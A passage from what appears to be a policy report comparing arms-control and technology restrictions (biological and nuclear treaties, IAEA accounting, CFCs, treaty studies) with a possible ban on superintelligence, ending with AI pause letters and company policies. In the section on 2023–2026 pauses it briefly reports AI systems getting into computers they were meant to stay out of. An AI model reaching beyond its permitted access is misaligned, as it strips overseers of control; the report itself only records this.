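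The United States also objected to what inspectors might learn. According to International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Mahley told a House subcommittee that details of American defences against germ warfare could give terrorists a roadmap, and that the biotechnology industry could lose costly research to competitors. Some other governments wanted the protocol to abolish export controls on biological equipment, which the United States would not accept, so the talks might have failed even without the American veto. James Leonard, a former American ambassador for disarmament, said at the same hearing that the text was flawed but still worth having.

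Mahley's argument is strong against using routine inspections to prove that a country has no weapons programme, but weaker against using inspections to investigate something suspicious. Two visits to Sverdlovsk were enough to trace the anthrax to its source, and if inspectors had had the right to go there in 1980, even a Soviet refusal would have been informative. Inspectors can also count some of the materials used to make biological weapons. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors found that the government had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to having produced germs for weapons. But Iraq had to let the inspectors in because it had just lost a war.

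The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. A working group that its members set up in 2022 failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed*. CBW Events (2026) counted ten working days left before the group had to report to a conference in 2027. In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that such a system could help members compare the information they already share, but can't replace an agreement to be inspected.

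### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they keep the right to use nuclear technology for power and other peaceful purposes. A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

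This bargain required the most powerful countries to give up almost nothing right away, so they could easily support it. Countries without the bomb have complained ever since that the five nuclear powers have not kept their side. A similar bargain on superintelligence would come too late, because it would let whoever built one first keep it.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and a country has to raise that share to about 90% for an efficient bomb. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

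The agency's basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should then hold 550. If inspectors measure only 542, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency calls that a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material could be used in a weapon with little further processing. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

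Accounting for nuclear material is least reliable at large plants that handle it in bulk. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors compensate by taking stock more often and watching the process itself, but nobody can account for the plutonium at such a plant precisely enough to rule out that one bomb's worth is missing.

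Iraq exposed a worse gap in inspections under the NPT, which in practice covered only the nuclear material that a member country declared. About twice a year, inspectors checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been working for years to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of its methods used huge electromagnets, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so few people were looking for them. Iraq had also planned to seize its declared fuel between two inspections and use it to make a single bomb.

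The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking whether countries told the truth about the nuclear material they declared, but it had hardly looked for material they didn't declare. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites, and in 1997 the board adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol also have to declare their uranium mines, the factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at a day's notice or less and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment that took place years earlier. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and some of the countries that worry the agency most have not accepted it.

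### From four nuclear powers to nine

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he feared that the four nuclear powers of the day might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In late 2026 there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed having the weapons) and North Korea. Of those last four, only North Korea had promised under the treaty not to build them.

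Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so the gap between the 25 nuclear-armed countries he feared and today's nine is a poor measure of what the NPT achieved. Some countries didn't build a bomb because an ally's weapons protected them. West Germany and Japan relied on the United States, which in the 1970s also used its protection to press South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning weapons work. The threat of sanctions deterred others. The superpowers feared nuclear war enough to share an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading, even while they aimed thousands of warheads at each other. A country that built a bomb could also become a target.

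These causes are hard to separate from the treaty, since they partly worked through it. A government is more willing to rely on an ally, or to do without a weapon altogether, if inspectors can tell it what its neighbours are doing. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry in the early 1990s by setting up an agency that lets each inspect the other. Alliances might also help prevent superintelligence, if the United States or China promised to protect its allies and share the benefits of AI with them. That would give other countries a reason not to build it, but it would not restrain the United States or China, the two countries most likely to do so.

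South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It had six, and material for a seventh, when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk disclosed the weapons program to the public in 1993. The country had less need of the weapons after Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and the white government may not have wanted to leave them to its successors. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, compared that with what was left, and found no sign that any was missing. They could not use this method to check a government's claim that it had deleted an AI model, because making a hidden copy uses up no material that they could find missing.

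### When a member shuts the door

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium work in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused it of enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

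Other governments had about 14 years' warning before North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. They tried aid, talks and sanctions, but none was willing to start a war to prevent it. They could act slowly because a first bomb is a small and crude arsenal, and North Korea's neighbours still had time to adapt after the test. An AI system that could rapidly improve itself might not leave governments time to adapt.

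Inspectors have lost track of enriched uranium in Iran that they once knew well. They were at Iran's nuclear sites almost daily before Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and they have not returned to the bombed sites since. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or find another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 60% material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven significant quantities.

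In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Two days after the November report, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until his government's conditions are met and the war that began in February 2026 has permanently ended, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the sites, but this does not establish where the uranium is.

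Iran complains that inspections help its enemies. Military strikes have twice followed critical findings by the agency, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Iran has an obvious motive for making that argument, but any government that lets in inspectors has to consider that their findings may be used to choose targets. A treaty that relies on force against cheats increases that worry. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also deprived the rest of the world of its best source of information about the uranium.

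New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps.

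Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a treaty that included China, and China refused. China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). That is well below half of what either the United States or Russia could deploy under New START. In February, American and Russian negotiators agreed to start talks as soon as possible. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks need to come down.

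A weapons cap that bound only two countries became unacceptable to one of them when a third country grew strong enough to matter. Scher and colleagues see the same weakness in an AI agreement between only the United States and China.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Uranium and plutonium are countable because nature doesn't supply them in a usable form, because making them takes large plants, and because a kilogram of either never becomes two. Germs multiply. A single bacterium that divides every half-hour can fill a litre with dense culture in about 20 hours, if the food lasts. Counting vials is therefore pointless, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a speck. AI depends on one ingredient of each kind:

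| | Uranium and plutonium | Germs | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where they come from | Large, specialised plants | Soil, sick animals, freezers | A few advanced factories | Training on many chips |
| Whether they multiply | No | Yes, overnight | No | Yes, by copying |
| Amount that matters | 8 or 25 kg | One live sample | Tens of thousands for a frontier model | One copy |
| Peaceful uses | Power, medicine | Vaccines, research, industry | Almost any kind of computing | Almost any kind of office work |

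AI chips are like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal therefore limited both the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment, which was capped at 3.67%, and inspectors checked both. Inspectors would likewise have to check how chips are used as well as how many there are. Testing a uranium sample reveals little beyond its enrichment, but examining a company's computations closely could reveal its most valuable secrets. The American biotechnology industry objected to inspections on the same grounds in 2001, when far less money was at stake.

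The amount of compute that inspectors would have to watch for would also keep changing, whereas a bomb needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1970. Older estimates suggest that the training compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen by two-thirds a year. If the uranium-235 needed for a bomb had fallen that fast, the agency's threshold would have dropped from 25 kilograms to less than half a gram within ten years, and inspectors could not have kept up.

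Once a model exists, it is more like a germ, because it is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast connection can copy it in half an hour. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Counting chips could therefore help prevent somebody from training a superintelligence, but it would be much less useful for recovering one that had already been trained.

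The methods are even harder to contain, as they were for nuclear weapons. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Inspectors could tolerate that leak because anyone who had the designs still needed uranium, a large plant and several years. The need for tens of thousands of chips to train AI similarly limits the danger from leaked AI methods, but that danger grows as the number of chips required falls.

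Neither treaty prevented the weapons it covers from being invented. Several countries had biological weapons decades before 1972, and the United States exploded its first atomic bomb 25 years before the NPT came into force, although some physicists had tried to keep the early results on fission out of the journals. The International Atomic Energy Agency could set 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount inspectors look for because people had already built bombs and knew roughly how much they took. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for superintelligence, and a treaty meant to prevent the first one would have to set its limit without that experience.

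## How often restrictions on technology have held

Recombinant DNA, biological weapons and nuclear weapons are not a fair sample, because they are famous cases. Several researchers have therefore looked more widely for technologies that people could have had but delayed, dropped or banned.

### Technologies that people delayed or dropped

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas tests the belief that powerful technologies always get built. One of his two lists of cases covers delays, which had widely varying causes. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone thought of the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones. Japan's shoguns held back firearms for 250 years, and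 infighting among officials slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach.

His other list covers technologies that governments considered and gave up. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then dropped the idea. In the early 1990s its military research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

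Many of these cases aren't restrictions. If an invention was missing because nobody had thought of it, its absence isn't evidence about whether a ban can hold. Maas finds only a few cases in which people held back because of risks, treaties, their country's reputation or public pressure, and some of those are doubtful. For example, he credits treaties with ending the weather control of the Vietnam era, but the American military stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, soon after the press exposed the operation, and the treaty against weather warfare didn't open for signature until 1977.

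The collection does support the weaker claim that governments sometimes drop a promising technology for reasons other than infeasibility. Maas thinks they have done so more often than their interests would predict. He is less hopeful about AI, partly because no single institution owns it and the public is less averse to it than to some of the technologies on his lists.

### Three resisted temptations

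AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. That excludes inventions nobody had thought of and weapons that didn't work. The group has finished three case studies, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what each restriction cost:

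| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with reflective particles | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

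Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, the best-known kind of geoengineering, would cost only $1–10 billion a year, according to AI Impacts' geoengineering case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), but opposition has held it back. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Environmental groups next opposed outdoor experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmentalists and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the flight never took place. Large countries seem unwilling to try stratospheric spraying without the evidence that such experiments would provide.

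The trillions in benefits shown in the table assume that the method works and does little harm, which the missing experiments were meant to test. The benefits would also be spread across the world. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, which is a much weaker incentive. That incentive may be growing, though, as Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present these methods as a possible emergency remedy for climate breakdown.

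The value forgone by restricting nuclear power depends on which fuel it would replace. AI Impacts supposes that, under different regulations, reactors rather than coal plants supplied a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour. That would save $16 billion a year. Coal also causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and about 2,000 lives a year. Gas has already replaced much of America's coal, so the incentive to build reactors is weaker than it was.

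Regulators in the United States kept adding safety rules for nuclear reactors, sometimes during construction, but never banned them. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided on its phase-out after the Fukushima accident that same year. France got about 70% of its electricity from reactors. These restrictions held because each country could decide for itself, and a reactor in France didn't defeat the purpose of closing one in Italy. Some restrictions on nuclear power are now loosening. In June 2025 the World Bank lifted its decades-long ban on financing it, according to Slashdot's *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost To Industry*.

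A human challenge trial deliberately infects volunteers, so researchers needn't wait for them to catch the disease. About 40,000 people from 165 countries offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19, according to Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, but the first challenge trial of a vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which puts the lives at stake at "many thousands". That is well below the figure in the table, so these estimates are rough.

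The same essay draws several lessons. Ethics boards and safety regulators lean towards refusing because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small enough for a taboo to work. Blocking the use of a technology also slows its improvement, because engineers learn by building. This effect may be weak for AI, since a company can improve its models and use them for research without releasing them.

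AI Impacts doubts its own evidence mainly because the people in its cases may not have been able to capture the value of the technologies. Cleaner air benefits everybody, but no power company can charge for it, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. AI companies expect to capture much of the value they create, so they face a stronger temptation than most of the people in these cases did.

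### Whether protest made the difference

A researcher who had taken part in protests against AI tried to estimate how much protest contributed to restraint in six areas: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and CFCs, which are chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The researcher chose areas where the forces behind a technology, or the reasons for opposing it, resembled those for AI, and spent two to five hours on each.

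Each estimate is how much protest raised the probability of a restriction, in percentage points. For example, if Germany's nuclear phase-out had a 50% chance without protests and a 70% chance with them, the protests added 20 points. The estimates are 10 to 30 points for the phase-out, 30 to 60 for the Harvard balloon, 30 to 50 for Europe's de facto moratorium on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons.

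Estimates of the protests' effects are informed guesses, as the researcher admits, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. The choice of cases also favours protest, because it mostly leaves out movements that achieved nothing. Genetically modified crops are still an interesting case, because biotechnology companies had a profitable product and lobbied hard, but lost in Europe without any disaster having turned people against the crops. They lost only in Europe, however, and American farmers went on planting tens of millions of hectares.

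### What 224 studies found about treaties

If local restrictions aren't enough for superintelligence, the record of treaties matters more. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt to measure that record in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, of which only 82 were good enough to combine statistically. They converted each result to a common scale so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour.

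Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. For example, child labour rose after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that this may be because repressive governments wanted the prestige of signing and faced no penalty for ignoring the treaty.

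The researchers also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They define enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a definite consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. This finding counts against any plan that relies on inspectors alone, because detecting violations does little to deter cheating unless a penalty follows.

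Inspection can still be useful, since a breach has to be noticed before anyone can punish it. The finding is also a correlation. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and if so, adding it to a treaty they dislike would achieve less. The review covers only the 53 treaties, out of more than 250,000, that somebody had studied quantitatively. A treaty that stops something from ever happening is especially hard to study this way.

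Treaties that emerged from small groups of countries did better. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that groups of fewer than about five seemed to have the advantage, perhaps because they already thought alike. The effects were also larger around the time of signing than after ratification, and Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports no effect by the time the treaties came into legal force. The researchers infer that negotiating changes behaviour more than the law does, but governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change.

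In 2015 Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen proposed three conditions for a treaty to work when its aims are not mainly economic. Its members need incentives that match their own interests, some institution has to reward compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups have to keep pressing for it. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* uses these conditions to explain why the voluntary code had not significantly changed policy in four rich countries after four years.

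### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that limits CFCs met all three conditions and is probably the most successful restriction on any technology. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans later that decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production. They strengthened the agreement in 1990 to end production. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

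Substitutes made restricting CFCs much easier. Spray cans were the first target because pumps and other propellants could replace CFCs cheaply. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder, and DuPont, the largest producer, at first fought regulation. By the mid-1980s it saw that a worldwide limit would create a market for replacement chemicals that it was well placed to make, and it began to support the treaty. Consumers hardly had to give anything up, since they could still have refrigerators that used a different gas.

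Governments also had unusually good incentives. American officials estimated the benefits to the United States at trillions of dollars, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, and the costs at about $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have paid for itself even if no other country had joined, which is a much easier situation than either of the games described at the start. Other countries had further reasons to join, because members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and a fund paid for much of the transition in poorer countries.

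The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using it to make foam. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could detect the breach without permission to inspect factories because monitoring stations in other countries can measure CFCs in the air, but secretly training an AI system leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

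It isn't clear what could substitute for superintelligence. Specialised AI systems might deliver much of what people hope for in medicine or engineering, and a company could sell them. But a government that wants superintelligence in order to get ahead of its rivals, or keep up with them, would gain little from an excellent system for designing drugs.

### Twelve cases and three ways to count

How often restrictions have held depends on what counts as success. The table is this report's own tally of a hand-picked sample of twelve cases. The first four columns of answers cover the four questions asked of every restriction, and the last three apply different tests of success. For a technology that already existed, "delayed" means that the restriction prevented its spread or use for at least five years.

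| Restriction | Existed already? | Who had to comply | Breach visible? | Cost of complying | Delayed 5+ years | No known breach | Never created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Barely | A small field | Hardly | Low | No | Yes | No |
| Embryos grown past 14 days, 1984 | No | Embryo laboratories | Partly | Low until 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human cloning, 1997 | No | Skilled fertility clinics | Hardly | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
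| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | No | Many laboratories | Hardly | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | No | A few laboratories | Partly | Low | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Treaty members | Hardly | Low for the US | No | No | No |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Yes | Members without the bomb | Mostly | High for some | Yes | No | No |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Producers, eventually worldwide | Yes | Low, with substitutes | Yes | No | No |
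| Cooling the planet with particles | No | Mainly large countries | Yes | High but dispersed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power in Italy, 1987 | Yes | One country | Yes | Billions a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 challenge trials, 2020 | Yes, for other diseases | Drug companies, researchers | Yes | High but dispersed | No | Yes | No |
| American exports of strong cryptography, to 2000 | Yes | American firms and programmers | Hardly | High | No | No | No |

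Of the twelve restrictions, six delayed the technology by at least five years, seven have no known breach, and four covered something that nobody is known to have created. The Montreal Protocol was a success but meets only one of these three criteria, so the counts can be a poor measure of success. The pause on recombinant DNA meets a different one, although it lasted only seven months.

A permanent halt to superintelligence would have to pass the last test, which a restriction on an existing technology fails from the start. Four of the twelve restrictions passed it, or four of the five on technologies that nobody had created when the restriction began. The higher rate is less encouraging than it looks, because hardly anyone had much to gain from three of those four technologies. The fourth, cooling the planet, could be worth trillions, but more to the world as a whole than to whoever paid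 for it. No large companies were making money from each step towards any of the four.

The verdicts also depend on how each restriction is defined. A start-up called Make Sunsets has released sulphur from balloons, less than ten grams a flight. If the restriction is on any outdoor release, rather than on cooling the planet, Make Sunsets has broken it and the last two totals each drop by one. The sample is also very small. Even if the twelve cases had been chosen at random, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

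These cases aren't a random sample, and neither are the longer lists. Maas and AI Impacts looked specifically for restraint, which makes it appear more common. Many of the listed technologies may also have been useless. Nobody needed Teller's giant bomb, for example, so leaving it unbuilt took little restraint. Maas also warns that restraint can be undercounted. Once a technology has been abandoned for long enough, people assume it could never have worked, and proposals that were quietly rejected may have left no record. Nobody knows whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

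Secret breaches can only make the record look better than it is. A tally in 1978 would have shown no known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, though the Soviet Union was already violating it. Including recent cases that nobody has yet been able to test, such as mirror bacteria, also makes the record look better.

### Electricity or a dangerous product

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the printing press, which lead to many other inventions and spread throughout the economy. By his account, some societies kept such technologies out for a long time, but all eventually adopted them. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press of its own until 1727. If superintelligence belongs in this class, there is almost no precedent for stopping it permanently.

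That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anybody tried to stop these technologies everywhere. Nobody with the power to stop electricity, for example, thought it might kill everyone. Individual inventors or small workshops also developed many of these technologies with modest equipment, whereas a frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips.

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the case studies for AI Impacts, prefers to compare AI with technologies that frightened people. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that ordinary regulation can stop one field for decades while the rest of society carries on. Most of his examples lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a halt meant to last a thousand. He also thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading, since innovation tends to happen in a few places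 that are hard to recreate elsewhere. American regulations seem to have slowed nuclear reactor design worldwide, and countries that build reactors today still use basic types from before 1970. This argument is weaker for AI because China already has a second centre of innovation.

On this view, superintelligence is a specific dangerous product, and a ban on it could leave most of AI alone, as the ban on CFCs did with the rest of chemistry. Only a few companies could build it, and they depend on a concentrated supply chain. People who want a ban would not have to give up the chatbots and coding tools they already use.

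The case for putting superintelligence in the other class is that companies already sell the models they build on the way to it. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that an AI company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. A nuclear reactor takes much longer to pay off, so politicians had less to lose by regulating it.

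Which class a ban on superintelligence belongs to depends largely on whether AI can keep improving without becoming superintelligence. If a recognisable step separates the two, such as a particular training method or a certain degree of autonomy, a ban on that step would resemble the bans on cloning or CFCs. If capability rises continuously, the ban would at some point have to stop a general-purpose technology from improving while its owners are making money from it. Chemists can identify CFCs exactly, but nobody can currently say which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a cautious limit would have to fall some way short of it and would give up more of AI's benefits.

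Even a restriction on superintelligence that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power could fail. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of reactors, so a policy that prevents nine out of ten removes most of the danger. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

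## Open letters and company pauses, 2023 to 2026

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for days or weeks at a time after their AI systems got into computers they were supposed to stay out of.

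### Three letters

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers. If the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. To show that a pause was possible, the signatories pointed to technologies that had already been held back, such as human cloning and heritable gene editing. But hardly anyone was making money from those technologies, whereas OpenAI already had paying customers.

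The terms were also hard to apply. Nobody can say exactly how powerful a model will be before it is trained, and no outside body had the right to inspect the laboratories. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so the company could arguably have met the terms for a while without changing its plans. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

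In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. This is a fair point about alignment research, but a weaker argument against using the six months to write rules, which the signatories also wanted.

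In October 2025 the institute tried again with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban with no end date, to be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory, so the coalition was politically broad.

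A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasts the 2025 statement's call for a global ban with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The 2025 proposal was still a pause, but probably a much longer one. It was also easier for companies to accept in the short run, because it covered something nobody had built, while the 2023 letter would have stopped the next model. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* stresses how much good people could still do with AI tools.

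The third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at publication, all employees of companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

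These employees wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to do so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported them in a statement that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The 2026 signatories had far more power to deliver what they asked for than the 2023 signatories, who mostly had none, but they asked for much less.

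### A promise to stop, and its withdrawal

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

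Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the example of two rivals, a side reasons this way when it expects the other to build. OpenAI had left itself a similar option in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

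Defenders of such policies reply that a promise can be useful even if it can be broken. They argue that a precaution several companies already take is easier to write into law, and that the companies will have learned which versions work. That may be right about precautions such as testing, but it is harder to see how it applies to a promise to stop, because companies get no practice at keeping it until doing so is expensive. Anthropic's promise to stop lasted less than two and a half years, and the company withdrew it while its models were getting closer to the abilities the policy covered.

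### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

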